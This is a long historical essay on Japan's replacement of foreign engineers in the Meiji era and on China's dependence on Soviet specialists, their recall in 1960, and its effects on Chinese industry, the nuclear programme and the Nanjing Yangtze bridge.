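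Iwasaki Hikomatsu, a mechanical engineer, graduated in May 1883 with no obligation to the ministry and no job. He found one in the navy through a personal contact. Yoshimoto Kamesaburō, a civil engineer who graduated the next year, recalled that the ministry took his class on reluctantly and gave them trivial work. Finding work for engineers remained a problem after the college ceased to exist. Kadono Chōkurō had a government scholarship for railway engineering and owed seven years' service in return, but in 1891 the government had no post for him. He went to the United States, and when he returned in 1896, several employers wanted him.

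Private companies could offer little help. Those that existed were often too small to pay an engineer, and some managed without one. In 1883 the minister of public works visited a cement plant at Onoda, in western Japan, and was surprised that it had no engineer. He advised the owner to consult the ministry's chief engineer, but the owner was afraid of the cost. The minister sent the engineer at the government's expense, who found nothing to correct.

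Many of the college's graduates did not want private work. They came mostly from samurai families, who made up about one-fifteenth of the population but supplied 10 of the 11 graduates sent to Britain in 1880. They had grown up seeing government service as honourable and manufacturing as beneath them. In 1884 the businessman Shibusawa Eiichi thought he had recruited an engineer for the Tokyo gasworks, but the man refused the job when he learned that the city planned to sell the gasworks to a private company. He saw no honour in private business. Dyer, who wanted his students to see engineers as the true revolutionaries, complained that "every Japanese student seems a born politician".

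Graduates who did enter factories often found that the foremen ran them. A foreman commonly hired, trained and paid the workers and assigned their tasks. Kuwada Gonpei, an engineer at the Kawasaki shipyard from 1903 to 1910, recalled that men would not start a job on a supervisor's order unless their foreman agreed. Young graduates walked around the works with nothing to do. Dyer's course had taught them to build things, but it could not give them authority over workers hired by the foremen. A trained Japanese engineer could therefore take over a foreigner's post and still have less practical control than the foreigner had had.

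Wada relies largely on memoirs, and he acknowledges that successful men tend to exaggerate the difficulties of their youth, while those who failed rarely publish their life stories. The typical experience could therefore have been better or worse than the memoirs suggest. But the employment figures support him. Of the college's chemistry graduates, 88 per cent went into public posts and only two into private companies. Wada accepts that the Ministry of Public Works replaced its foreigners quickly, but it was training more engineers than it needed to replace them.

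Critics had predicted this before the college opened, asking what its graduates would do in a country with no industry. Yamao answered that "if you create people, they will find industry". Yasunaga Yoshiaki, an engineer who had graduated from the college, told this story at a professional meeting in 1891, almost two decades later, so the wording may reflect hindsight. Yasunaga was not yet persuaded that Yamao had been right, and regretted that industry had not grown as fast as the number of engineers.

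Judging by the next decade, Yamao was partly right. Private companies employed no engineers in 1880 but 182 in 1890, and by 1900 they employed more than the government did. A boom in new companies began in 1886, and engineers' pay rose with it. Sugahara Kōran earned 35 yen a month at the government's railway bureau, and in 1888 a private employer paid him 120. Besides the engineers themselves, this demand depended on the government's financial policy, on investors, and on the wars of 1894–1895 and 1904–1905. The early graduates had to wait for these conditions, and the state mostly supported them by giving them jobs until industry could.

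### Operating and repairing, copying and designing

By the mid-1890s Japanese staff could run and repair almost everything on their railways, but they learned to build new equipment more slowly. In 1893 the railway's workshop at Kobe completed the first locomotive made in Japan, under the British superintendent R. F. Trevithick. Japanese workers cast the cylinders and other parts, with only one foreign foreman in the shop, but the frame plates and steel tubes came from Britain.

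Hayashi does not count this as independence, because skilled men had made the engine almost by hand. Its parts were not interchangeable with those of other engines, so only the workshop that built it could repair it. He dates self-reliance in railway technology to the decade after 1910, because by then Japan could make locomotives as standard industrial products.

The railway learned to build express locomotives by buying foreign ones to study. In 1910 it ordered 50 to the same basic specification: 26 from the United States, 12 from Germany and 12 from Britain. When the first arrived, Japanese engineers measured and tested every part and built an exact copy from the same materials. They also compared how manufacturers in each country had interpreted the specification. The British engines, for example, came without the device for superheating steam that the Japanese had asked for. The next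 year the Japanese engineers improved on the design by enlarging the boiler and the water tank.

Japan Journal dates the first entirely Japanese steam locomotive to 1911, and Hayashi puts fully domestic production in 1912. The difference probably depends on what each counts as entirely Japanese. Japan also regained control of its import duties in 1911 and raised them on machinery, which gave local manufacturers protection they had lacked under the unequal treaties. In 1919, almost half a century after Japan's first train, the railway workshop at Hamamatsu built the first C51, a new class of express engine that Japanese engineers had designed for the country's narrow track. For electric locomotives, Japan again relied on imports at first. It bought several types in the 1920s, had trouble with them, and produced its own standard model in 1928.

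Shipbuilding followed a similar course. All six battleships with which Japan began the war against Russia in 1904 came from British yards. Hayashi notes that Japanese shipbuilders could already prepare a basic design but lacked experience with details and construction methods, so they ordered ships abroad and asked for complete sets of drawings. The last and most important order was for the battlecruiser *Kongō*. The British company Vickers designed her and finished building her in 1913, while Japanese engineers went to its yard to learn. Japanese yards then built three sister ships to the same design, partly with British materials. *Fusō*, a Japanese-designed battleship, entered service in 1915.

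The navy did not depend on *Kongō*'s builder, Vickers, in the way it had depended on Verny. If Vickers had failed to deliver, Japan could still have sailed and repaired its fleet and built older types of ship. It bought *Kongō* to get the most advanced ship available and to learn how to build more. Such an import can strengthen a country's independence if its engineers are good enough to learn from what they receive.

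Steel was harder, because a furnace that works in one country may fail with another country's coal. The government built a large steelworks at Yawata, in northern Kyushu, using a design from the German company Gutehoffnungshütte, and hired Germans to start it up. Workers lit the first blast furnace in February 1901, but it produced far less iron than planned and lost a lot of money. The works shut it down in July 1902, having already parted with its German chief engineer.

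The works then turned to Noro Kageyoshi, a metallurgist who had studied in London and in Freiberg, Germany, and had taught at the Imperial University. He had dealt with a similar failure at Kamaishi, in the north-east, where the government had given up on a British-equipped ironworks in 1883. In 1894 he helped its new private owner run one of the abandoned furnaces on coke. At Yawata he blamed much of the trouble on poor coke and a furnace whose inner shape did not suit it. He had the furnace altered, but an attempt to restart it in April 1904 failed after little more than two weeks. The works improved its coke and restarted the furnace in July, and it kept running.

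Operators who had learned only the German procedure could not have done this, because that procedure had failed. Noro needed to know why a furnace had a particular shape and what would happen if he changed it. Hayashi concludes that foreign engineers contributed little to Japanese iron-making, in contrast to the railways. That seems harsh on the Germans, since all of Noro's work was based on their plant, but they had not adapted it to Japanese materials. By 1904 a former student of Western metallurgy could correct a Western design, but in 1913 Japan still imported more steel than it produced.

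## How did China come to rely on Soviet specialists, and why did they leave in 1960?

Half a century after Japan's Yawata works hired Germans to start its first furnace, the Japanese engineers still in Manchuria were serving as foreign experts in China. China's new government had them teach young Chinese staff but did not trust them. According to Giorcelli and Li, officials barred the Japanese from operating the newer Soviet machines for fear that they might spy for Japan or the United States. So as Soviet machines replaced Japanese ones, China needed Soviet specialists to teach people how to use the new machines.

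The government also made it harder to learn from anyone but the Soviets. In 1952 it closed most university English departments or merged them into others, while Russian teaching expanded, according to Zhang Jing, a historian of China's foreign experts. Spengler's German study of Chinese science policy, *Der Abzug der sowjetischen Berater und die Neuorientierung der Wissenschaftspolitik* (1975), cites press reports that China printed over three million copies of Soviet textbooks in 1953 alone. The American-led embargo would have kept most Western engineers away anyway, but Chinese engineers whose only foreign language was Russian could not read Western journals either.

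### From the building site to the ministry

For a new factory, Soviet specialists surveyed the geology, helped choose the site, supplied the designs and directed construction. Then they trained the people who would run it. The two governments expected them to stay about three years on average. Giorcelli and Li describe classes for engineers in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with lectures on planning and organisation. Supervisors learned statistics, quality control and how to manage workers. Under one Soviet rule, each outgoing shift had to inspect its machines and hand them over in good order so the next shift could start at once.

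The Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, visited the Anshan steelworks in Manchuria and concluded that Chinese experts ran all production there. He said that in India the British and Americans never let Indians manage the most important parts of a plant. Nehru may have seen only what his hosts chose to show him, but the training was clearly meant to let Chinese staff take over.

The specialists' work often started late. Soviet factories had to make much of the equipment to order and lacked the capacity. Some specialists had to learn to operate a new machine before they could go to China and teach others to use it, and then had to wait for interpreters. Because the specialists knew particular machines and the interpreters knew the vocabulary of a particular project, ministries could not easily move them to another plant that was ready.

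The most senior Soviet specialists in the ministries and research bodies were called advisers. Li Zhang, in *Soviet experts in Chinese Academy of Sciences*, explains that advisers helped to design organisations, rules and general plans, while those called experts usually worked on specific technical problems. Viktor Kovda, a soil scientist, arrived in October 1954 to advise the Academy's president. He toured its institutes and three months later proposed that China draw up a national plan for research. China produced its first long-term science plan in 1956. Kovda's successor, Boris Lazarenko, helped draft it from beginning to end and wrote the brief for work on electrical machining, his own field.

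Li Zhang credits both men with a large part in building Chinese science. Spengler is much less impressed by the plan, arguing that few of the Soviet scientists involved knew how their Chinese colleagues worked, and that the plan included research for which China had neither the equipment nor the people. Unlike Spengler, Li Zhang had access to the Academy's archive, but Li Zhang also works for one of the Academy's institutes. The two judgements are compatible, since a plan can establish new fields of research while setting goals that are too ambitious for them.

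### The scale of the 156 Projects

Giorcelli and Li value the 156 Projects at $80 billion in 2020 prices, equal to 45.7 per cent of China's GDP in 1949. This gives a fair idea of the ambition, but China spread the spending over many years, and 1949 was a poor year at the end of a civil war. The two governments discussed 156 civilian projects, but the final list had 139.

Steel took 45 per cent of the investment, and most of the other projects were power stations, coal mines and machinery works. Only two were in light industry. The projects together employed about 5.5 million people, 3 per cent of China's workforce but equal to almost 40 per cent of its industrial employment in 1952. Only ten projects stood on the sites of older enterprises. Most of the others were in the north-east and the interior, close to raw materials and harder for an enemy to attack.

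Soviet designers meant each plant to duplicate one in the Soviet Union. The 304 steel plants, for instance, were copies of 14 Soviet originals. China didn't have to design the plants itself, but the drawings, the machines and the people who understood both came from one country. Equipment and specialists were due to keep arriving until 1963, but the specialists left in 1960.

China paid for what it received. The Soviet Union gave no grants and lent $300 million, a tenth of what China had asked for. Giorcelli and Li write that the two sides priced the machinery at world market rates. The Chinese Communist Party later complained that many Soviet goods had cost far more than that. The complaint covered imports in general, not just machinery, so both statements may be true.

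Chinese engineers and workers also trained in the Soviet Union. One count, of unclear origin, gives some 14,000 students and 38,000 trainees. The student figure is plausible. The Wilson Center's *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* puts several thousand Chinese students in the Soviet Union in 1958, and a degree took several years, so the total over the decade could well have passed 10,000. The trainee figure is harder to check. Even if all 38,000 went to the 156 Projects, each project would have received about 270 trainees for an average workforce of nearly 40,000, so most workers would have had to learn from these trainees or from the specialists in China.

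### Fewer advisers, more factories

China began to limit the number of Soviet advisers well before the alliance broke down. In 1953 the Academy of Sciences planned to hire eight, and the next year it cut the number to three. In early 1955 the academy wanted seven more but hired four, partly because A. F. Maltsev, a senior Soviet adviser in Beijing, thought it should make better use of the ones it had.

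Li Zhang also reports serious conflict in some administrative and military departments over how much power the advisers had. The advisers had no formal right to make decisions, but an official who rejected their advice was rejecting the experience of the country China had promised to learn from. In July 1955 China's cabinet, the State Council, ruled that departments could hire advisers only for urgent work that could not start without them. Anyone who came to solve a purely technical problem would be classed as a technical expert instead.

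The government later dropped the title of adviser altogether and called the specialists experts instead. Li Zhang dates this to the end of 1957, while Zhang Jing dates it to after October 1958 and says the Soviet party's Central Committee had suggested it. The change removed a title that implied authority over Chinese officials, but it did not reduce China's need for the specialists.

Chinese leaders had also begun to criticise how their own officials copied the Soviet Union. In January 1956 Zhou Enlai told the party's Central Committee that there had been haste, blind faith and mechanical copying. Later that year Lu Dingyi, the party's head of propaganda, told people to stop calling Pavlov's theory socialist and Mendel's genetics capitalist. At a conference in Chengdu in March 1958, Mao Zedong complained that he had gone without eggs and chicken soup for three years because a Soviet article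 had advised against them.

The party called the alternative to foreign help *zili gengsheng*, usually translated as "self-reliance", a slogan it had used in its wartime bases. In 1958 Mao told planners to depend mainly on China's own efforts and treat foreign help as secondary. That year he also began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign for very rapid growth that led to famine and industrial collapse. Its organisers wanted mass effort to overcome limits that both Chinese and Soviet engineers considered real.

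Self-reliance also required more trained people. The number of engineering students rose from 30,300 in 1949–1950 to 177,600 in 1957–1958, according to Spengler, but research scientists took longer to train. When the Academy expanded its advanced training in 1957, it advertised 361 places and found only 268 qualified candidates.

Yet China was still ordering Soviet factories. *Soviet-Chinese Relations, 1945–1970*, a Soviet official history, lists an agreement of August 1958 for help with 47 plants and another of February 1959 for 78 more. The second was worth about 5 billion old roubles. Under both, the Soviet Union would send specialists to install the equipment and train staff, and hand over the licences and drawings China needed to make the products itself. The history is hostile to Mao, but it also quotes Zhou's public thanks in 1959 for help with 125 new enterprises, the combined total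 of the two agreements.

The number of specialists in China at one time fell from 2,419 in 1958, according to the Wilson Center, to about 1,500 in July 1960. But there were roughly as many in early 1955, if the counts cover the same kinds of people. At the Academy, short visits and joint research replaced long appointments after 1957, and the number of Soviet visitors rose sharply. China was relying less on Soviet advisers to run its institutions, but still needed Soviet designs and people to build its industry.

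Moscow also limited the help it gave. By the late 1950s it treated semiconductors and computers as confidential and titanium alloys as top secret, and it delayed, reduced or refused the Academy's requests for experts in such fields. In June 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew his promise of further help with nuclear weapons.

### The earlier offers of recall

When Moscow recalled its specialists, the Soviet Embassy in Beijing (1960) claimed in a note to the Chinese foreign ministry that Moscow had offered to withdraw them twice before and that China had asked them to stay. According to the note, the Soviet government first proposed bringing its experts home from China and the other socialist countries at the end of 1956 and the beginning of 1957, because these countries had by then trained enough people of their own. Most of them agreed, but China did not. Moscow repeated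 the offer in the summer of 1958, after Chinese leaders complained to Khrushchev about some of the Soviet advisers, and China again wanted them to stay.

Chinese leaders had little reason to publicise these offers once they were accusing Moscow of betrayal. Their party's letter of 29 February 1964, printed in *Seven Letters Exchanged Between the Central Committees* (Foreign Languages Press, 1964), has a section on the experts that covers the 1960 recall in detail but neither confirms nor denies the earlier offers.

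Other evidence makes it credible that the first offer was made. On 30 October 1956, during the uprising in Hungary, the Soviet government publicly offered to discuss with other socialist states whether its advisers should remain. Khrushchev (1960) gave East Germany's ruling party the same account as the embassy in *Letter, Khrushchev to the Central Committee of The Socialist Unity Party*. East Germany belonged to the group of countries he said had received the offer, so he would have been foolish to invent it.

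In 1957 Mao expected China to outgrow its need for Soviet experts, but he did not think it had done so yet. He told Edgar Faure, a former French prime minister, that China would be helpless without Soviet experts and machines, but that the experts would leave once their work was done.

The evidence for the 1958 offer comes mainly from the Soviet side, and the East Germans could not have checked it from their own experience, but it is still plausible. Khrushchev's talks with Mao in Beijing ended on 3 August, and five days later the two governments signed the agreement for 47 plants, which required more Soviet specialists. China would hardly have signed it if it had wanted the specialists to leave. In both cases, though, Moscow made a proposal that China could refuse, whereas in 1960 it announced a decision.

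### The note of July 1960

The embassy gave three main reasons for the recall. Its longest complaint was about propaganda. In April 1960 the Chinese party had published a set of articles called *Long Live Leninism*, which attacked Soviet views on war, peace and revolution without naming the Soviet party. Chinese officials handed out a Russian edition to Soviet experts. On 19 May, according to the embassy, an office director at an electrical research institute in Guangzhou asked the experts working there to discuss it. Two senior Chinese officers argued the same case at a meeting with Soviet military experts.

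Chinese evidence broadly supports this complaint. Zhang Jing finds that in the later 1950s politics increasingly displaced professional matters in official contacts with the experts. During the Great Leap Forward, the bureau in charge of foreign experts briefed them regularly on the campaign so that they would understand the party's policy and support it in their work. The bureau also had orders not to draw them into mass debates, and practice varied from place to place. Chinese officials may have seen the briefings as explaining their policies to guests, but by 1960 those policies included open disagreement with the experts' own government.

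The embassy also complained that Chinese officials ignored the experts' advice and sometimes made a show of burning their recommendations and technical rules. Khrushchev added that Chinese workers called such advice outdated and conservative. This fits the Great Leap Forward, when the party was campaigning against waste and "conservative ideas". The claim about burning documents is less well supported, because the embassy gave no place or date.

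The third complaint, that the Chinese were spying on the experts, had the least support. The embassy wrote only that it was "difficult not to believe" what some of the experts had reported.

Moscow could treat an insult to some of its specialists in China as a reason to withdraw them all. No British minister could have withdrawn every British engineer in Japan because Japan's finance ministry overruled Shand on banknotes. Ignoring a foreign expert's advice is not in itself a breach of contract, and Shand went on working for the ministry.

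The embassy said the specialists had asked to go home, and some probably had. *Soviet and Chinese Comrades Look Back at the Friendship Decade*, which draws on interviews with people from both countries, describes warm relations between 1953 and 1956, so the later distrust must have shocked those who had known the earlier years. But individual requests would not have required a general recall. Of the Academy's experts who had left by the end of August, 22 had completed their tasks and 19 had not. Several of the 19 had arrived only between March and June, so Soviet institutions were still sending people to China a few weeks before the government recalled everyone.

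Chinese accounts say that Moscow gave notice on 16 July 1960. The archive dates the note 18 July, but its copy, which comes from the East German party's files, is undated. Khrushchev enclosed a copy of the note in his 18 July letter to that party, so the archive's date probably comes from the letter. The embassy could have delivered the original in Beijing two days earlier.

The figures for the recall come from different sides:

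| | Figure | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in China at the time of the recall | About 1,500 | Khrushchev, July 1960 |
| Specialists recalled | 1,390 | Chinese party, in the letter printed by Foreign Languages Press |
| Contracts and supplementary contracts cancelled | 343 | Chinese party, same letter |
| Scientific and technical cooperation projects cancelled | 257 | Chinese party, same letter |

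Khrushchev's figure of 1,500 was a round number, so its difference from 1,390 may mean very little. The *People's Daily* had already published all three Chinese figures in December 1963, but it was the Chinese party's newspaper, so this is not independent confirmation. The figure of 343 includes supplements to existing contracts, so there must have been fewer separate agreements.

The Chinese party also wrote that the whole withdrawal took a month, but at the Academy it took about two. Thirteen of the Academy's 44 Soviet experts and students had left by 30 July, and the last two left on 14 September. By Zhang Jing's count, the recall was not complete at the end of 1960. For most factories the difference between one month and two hardly mattered, because a specialist who had planned to spend another year training operators could not do the job in two months.

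### Khrushchev, Mao and the historians

The specialists left because of the Sino-Soviet split, the breakdown of the alliance between the two governments. Historians disagree about which side was more to blame. In February 1956 Khrushchev denounced Stalin, whose methods Mao still admired in part. Khrushchev also wanted peaceful coexistence with the United States, while Mao thought this would weaken revolutions elsewhere. In August 1958 China began shelling islands held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan, and Soviet leaders feared that China would drag them into a nuclear war. The two parties clashed openly at a meeting in Bucharest in June 1960, less than a month before the Soviet Union recalled the specialists.

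Lorenz Lüthi, in *The Sino-Soviet Split* (2008), holds Mao mostly responsible for the split. H-Diplo's *Roundtable Reviews, Vol. IX, No 25* (2008) summarises his argument that the two parties fell out over ideology, mainly because Mao was becoming more radical. He wanted a faster, more revolutionary route to communism just as Soviet leaders were moving away from one. The historian Chen Jian also emphasises Mao's revolutionary aims. *Introduction to the Special Issue on China and the USSR* describes Chen's interest in which party would lead the world revolution, and in how Khrushchev's attack on Stalin made Mao more determined to continue his own revolution.

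In *Between aid and restriction*, Shen Zhihua, a Chinese historian of the Soviet experts, and Yafeng Xia give more weight to Khrushchev's calculations. They argue that he agreed to nuclear cooperation in 1954 only because he needed Mao's support against rivals in Moscow, and that the Taiwan crisis later frightened him into reversing his policy. They also find that the Chinese Communist Party agreed with much of the Soviet line in 1956. If so, Khrushchev's attack on Stalin did not make a break inevitable, and both leaders' choices from 1958 onwards matter more.

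Wang, in *The Quarrelling Brothers*, goes further in Mao's defence. He cites a Chinese foreign policy document, revised and approved by Mao in February 1959, with instructions for officials to respect the Soviet Union's leading position among socialist countries and strengthen cooperation with it. Wang thinks Chinese leaders hoped to repair the relationship until at least early 1961, because a break would benefit the United States. The document shows what Mao wanted officials to do, but it does not rule out that he was provoking Moscow in other ways, and his party published *Long Live Leninism* just over a year later.

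Lüthi's case explains well why the alliance deteriorated, and Mao did much to create the quarrel. It explains less well why the specialists had to leave within weeks. Khrushchev decided to use them in the quarrel, when he could have stopped sending new people and let the existing contracts run out, as Japanese ministries had done with their foreign employees, or recalled only those who complained of mistreatment. China says it asked him to reconsider, and he refused.

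The Chinese party called the recall an attempt to put political pressure on China. An article in a Soviet newspaper on 16 August 1960, when the specialists were still preparing to leave, gives that reading some support. Its writer asked whether even a country as large as China could successfully build socialism in isolation from the other socialist states.

China's leaders did not give way and ask for the specialists back, though Khrushchev may have hoped they would. In November 1963 the Soviet party offered to send experts again. The Chinese party replied that it could not trust the offer, and that China would be glad to send its own experts if the Soviet economy needed help.

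## What stopped when the Soviet specialists left, and how did China carry on?

When the Chinese party turned down Moscow's offer of new experts in February 1964, China's factories had gone more than three years without most of the old ones. Plants that were already running depended on the specialists least. The CIA's *Dependence of Communist China on the Soviet Bloc for Industrial Development* (1961) counts 166 large plants that Moscow agreed to help build between 1950 and 1956, a slightly longer list than the 156 Projects. By the end of 1959, China had finished 130 of them and received $1.35 billion of the $2.025 billion worth of equipment it was due. The other 36, and most of the 125 plants in the 1958 and 1959 agreements, still needed Soviet machines and specialists.

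In the letter that refused the offer, the Chinese party complained that design and research projects had stopped halfway, work had halted on some building sites, and factories on trial runs had missed their dates for full production. Soviet machinery sales to China also fell, from about $500 million in 1960 to about $110 million in 1961 and less than $30 million in 1962. But China paid for these machines largely with farm products, and after several bad harvests it had much less to sell, so it would have had to cancel many orders even if the specialists had stayed.

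The CIA tried to work out at the end of 1960 what each industry could do alone:

| Industry | What China could do | What it still needed from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks, tractors and coal | Meet nearly all its own needs | Very little |
| Electric power | Make about two-thirds of the machinery for new power stations | The largest generators |
| Aluminium | Build and equip refineries | Rolling mills and presses to shape the metal |
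| Cement | Equip small plants | Kilns and gears for large plants, which its factories could make only by putting off more urgent work |
| Jet fighters | Build airframes and engines to Soviet designs | New designs, special alloys, instruments and spare parts |

Repair was a weakness even where production was going well. The CIA thought Chinese factories were not ready to make spare parts for much of the machinery that had arrived in recent years, so a rolling mill or generator that broke down would stay idle longer. It expected the navy to strip some of its Soviet-built ships for parts to keep the others at sea. These were forecasts by outsiders with limited information, but they suggest that many Chinese plants could operate their equipment, the first level of independence, but had not yet reached the second.

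### The recall and the Great Leap Forward

By July 1960 the Great Leap Forward had been damaging the economy for two years. According to *Soviet-Chinese Relations, 1945–1970*, its planners had aimed to multiply industrial output by 6.5 in five years. By China's official figures, the grain harvest fell from 200 million tonnes in 1958 to 170 million in 1959 and about 144 million in 1960. On 6 June 1960, almost six weeks before Moscow announced the recall, the party leadership issued an emergency order to bring grain to Beijing. Most estimates of the famine's death toll lie between 15 and 45 million.

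The recall cannot have caused those harvests. Most of the specialists worked in factories, design offices and universities, and they were still there when the worst of the decline began. In *The Great Leap Forward* (2005), the economists Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang attribute about a third of the fall in grain output between 1958 and 1961 to the government's diversion of labour and other resources from farming to industry, and more than a quarter to the government taking so much grain that farm workers were too hungry to work properly. They do not measure the loss of Soviet specialists as a cause.

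The damage to industry is harder to divide between the Soviet withdrawal and the Great Leap Forward, because the same factories suffered from both. Steel output fell from 18.7 million tonnes in 1960 to 8.7 million in 1961 and 6.7 million in 1962. Much of the lost output had come from small, inefficient works that opened during the Leap and never needed Soviet engineers. The government closed many of them, cut back construction, and sent about 20 million people from the towns to the countryside because it could not feed them.

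The CIA predicted that China's industrial output would grow by 16 per cent a year until 1965 if the Soviet Union and its allies went on helping, and by 10 per cent if they all stopped. Without their help, output in 1965 would be 25 per cent lower. The CIA based this mainly on steel and electricity. For electricity, it expected 195 billion kilowatt-hours in 1965 with help and 150 billion without. China's official figure for 1965 is 67.6 billion, about 127 billion below the forecast with help. By this rough comparison, losing all outside help would explain 45 billion of the shortfall, or a little over a third.

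Even a third is uncertain. The CIA's higher forecast assumed that China would keep growing at roughly the speed of the Leap, which it could not have done however many Soviet engineers had stayed. The lower forecast assumed that China would lose Eastern European help as well as Soviet help. China did much worse than even this forecast, so the recall was probably not the main cause of the industrial collapse.

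Chinese leaders had an incentive to blame the Soviet Union and the weather. Taiwan Today, published by the rival government in Taipei, quotes a *People's Daily* editorial of 4 December 1963 that blamed "serious natural calamities" for the lost harvests and attacked Moscow for withdrawing its technicians. Some leaders were franker among themselves. In January 1962 Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state, told a large party conference that peasants in Hunan had blamed the disaster three parts on nature and seven parts on people. In 1981, after Mao's death, the party formally named the errors of the Leap as the main cause, followed by natural disasters and the cancelled Soviet contracts.

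Many Chinese people also heard that they had gone hungry because Moscow was demanding its loans back. The CIA's *Economic Relations in the Sino-Soviet Alliance* (1960) estimates that China had borrowed about $1.3 billion, mostly for weapons, and repaid about $800 million by 1960. In 1961 Moscow let China postpone about $320 million that it owed on trade, and lent it 500,000 tonnes of sugar. China chose to repay its debts early. China exported food during the famine, partly to pay the Soviet Union, but its own government decided how much grain to take from the villages.

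Moscow's version was just as convenient. *Soviet-Chinese Relations* blames China's difficulties on poverty and Mao's mistakes, and leaves out the harm done by cancelling hundreds of contracts and projects. Mao's mistakes may themselves have stemmed partly from China's dependence on the Soviet Union, before any specialist went home. Country Studies' *The Great Leap Forward, 1958-60* suggests that Mao began the Leap partly because he doubted that Soviet aid would be large or reliable enough, though it calls the evidence sketchy.

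### The nuclear programme

The effects of the recall are easier to see in the nuclear programme, because historians can follow it project by project and China's leaders protected it from many of the cuts they made elsewhere. In October 1954 Mao told Khrushchev that he wanted help with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev suggested China save its money and rely on Soviet protection, but offered a small research reactor. Three months later the Chinese leadership secretly approved a weapons programme.

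Soviet help then grew, according to Shen and Xia. Under an agreement of April 1955, Soviet specialists helped to install a reactor and a cyclotron, a machine for nuclear research, outside Beijing. In 1956 China joined a new international research institute at Dubna, near Moscow, and agreed to pay a fifth of its costs. Many of China's leading nuclear physicists worked there. On 15 October 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China build a complete nuclear industry. It promised equipment for enriching uranium, sample missiles, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with technical documents.

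Soviet scientists also taught in China. Yevgeny Vorobyev led about a dozen of them at the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics from May 1957. A former head of the institute told Shen that it had about 60 nuclear physicists when Vorobyev arrived and 6,000 when he left in November 1959. The second figure probably includes technicians and other staff, since no country could have trained that many physicists in two and a half years, but it gives some idea of how fast the programme grew.

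Moscow limited what these specialists could teach. Aleksandr Savel'ev, a general sent in 1959 to train Chinese missile troops, had orders to discuss only equipment China had already received. Other Soviet teachers were so afraid of revealing secrets that they repeated what newspapers had already published. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who directed China's advanced weapons programmes, concluded that the Soviet Union wanted China to copy outdated equipment and remain well behind.

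The Soviet Union never sent the teaching model. Soviet officials asked for a special storeroom, objected that it was not secure enough, and approved it after the Chinese improved it. According to a Russian account, the model and documents sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for about half a year while officials waited for permission to send them. Khrushchev had turned against the delivery after China shelled the islands off Taiwan in 1958 without consulting him.

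In a letter dated 20 June 1959, which Zhou Enlai received six days later, the Soviet party said it was suspending delivery to avoid endangering talks with the United States and Britain on banning nuclear tests. It proposed to revisit the question in two years, and argued that China would lose nothing by waiting because it would need at least that long to produce the nuclear material. In July, Zhou told the ministry in charge that China would start from the beginning and do the work itself, and that it planned to take eight years. The Chinese later code-named the bomb project 596, after the year and month of the letter.

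China's nuclear planners therefore had a year's warning that Soviet help might end, while most factory managers had almost none. The nuclear programme also lost its specialists a little earlier. Moscow recalled those at the main research institute in June 1960. Five men installing equipment at the uranium enrichment plant in Lanzhou, in the north-west, left China on 8 July, eight days before the general recall. The last Soviet nuclear specialists had gone by 23 August. The specialists took important drawings with them, although some left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

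The Soviet Union had promised to help with 30 nuclear projects. By September 1960 only nine were complete, and another nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Designs were finished or nearly finished for 16 of the 30. For the rest, Chinese engineers often had to start again because they had not yet mastered the Soviet designers' methods, so they had to work out solutions that already existed in Soviet files.

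But China kept a great deal. It had uranium mines, a working reactor, research institutes and several unfinished factories, with a ministry in charge of them. Between July 1955 and the end of 1959, 233 Soviet experts had helped design and build its nuclear plants, and about 260 Chinese had trained in that work in China or the Soviet Union. Some leaders wanted to suspend the programme in 1961 because of the famine, but Nie argued for continuing and won. In November 1962 the party put Zhou at the head of a special committee that could call on other ministries for people and materials. The Lanzhou plant produced its first enriched uranium of the required quality in January 1964, and on 16 October 1964 China tested an atomic bomb at Lop Nur, in the western region of Xinjiang.

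The recall may have delayed the test by about a year. At the end of 1960, the CIA thought 1963 the most likely year for it if Soviet aid did not fall off sharply. But it is hard to say how much sooner the test would have come with full Soviet help, because the CIA called its evidence fragmentary and the Soviet refusal of 1959 had already slowed the work. Even with the delays, China finished earlier than Zhou's eight-year plan required.

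Shen and Xia conclude that Soviet aid laid the foundation for China's nuclear industry. In the longer version of their study, they make the stronger claim that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without its agreements with Moscow. The list of plants, designs and trained people supports their claim about the date, because China had very little of this in 1954 and no other country would have supplied so much.

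Soviet help was less of a "foundation" for the scientists who led the work, many of whom had trained in the West before the alliance began. Qian Sanqiang, who headed the Institute of Physics, had studied in Paris, and Deng Jiaxian, a leading theorist of the bomb project, had a doctorate from Purdue University. Qian Xuesen, who led missile research, had taught at the California Institute of Technology. Soviet specialists gave them institutions, equipment and a much larger trained staff. Without these Western-trained scientists, China would have found it far harder to replace what Moscow withheld.

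China found it harder to design missiles than to copy them. In November 1960, less than three months after the last nuclear specialists left, it launched a short-range missile copied from a model the Soviet army had already retired. By Chinese accounts, a longer-range missile that Chinese engineers designed themselves crashed on its first flight in March 1962, and an improved version did not fly successfully until June 1964.

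### The bridge at Nanjing

Few civilian projects had as high a priority for money and talent as the nuclear programme. One that went ahead was the road and rail bridge over the Yangtze at Nanjing. Until it opened, trains between Beijing and Shanghai had to cross the river by ferry.

Soviet engineers had helped China build its first bridge over the Yangtze, at Wuhan. Their leader, Konstantin Silin, worked with Chinese engineers on a new way of setting the piers in the riverbed, and the bridge opened in October 1957 after about two years. At Nanjing the water was deeper and more mud and sand covered the rock. Chinese engineers had to design new foundations and longer spans, 160 metres instead of Wuhan's 128. Construction began in January 1960. When the builders could no longer count on Soviet steel, the Anshan steelworks developed a stronger Chinese steel for the bridge.

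Trains began crossing the bridge at Nanjing in the autumn of 1968, and road traffic followed in December. The government presented the bridge as proof of self-reliance, and in this case the claim is largely fair. The bridge belongs at the fourth level of independence, designing, because no existing drawing fitted the river there.

The engineers still owed much to earlier foreign training. Many had learned from the Soviet team at Wuhan, and Anshan had expanded with Soviet equipment. Others drew on an older Chinese bridge-building tradition that had American roots. Mao Yisheng, who directed construction of a large bridge over the Qiantang River in the 1930s, had studied at Cornell and the Carnegie Institute of Technology.

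The Nanjing bridge took almost nine years to build, more than four times as long as the Wuhan bridge. The loss of Soviet steel and advice can explain only part of the difference. The river was also harder to bridge at Nanjing, money and materials ran short after the Great Leap Forward, and the last two years of work coincided with the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against much of his own party and government.

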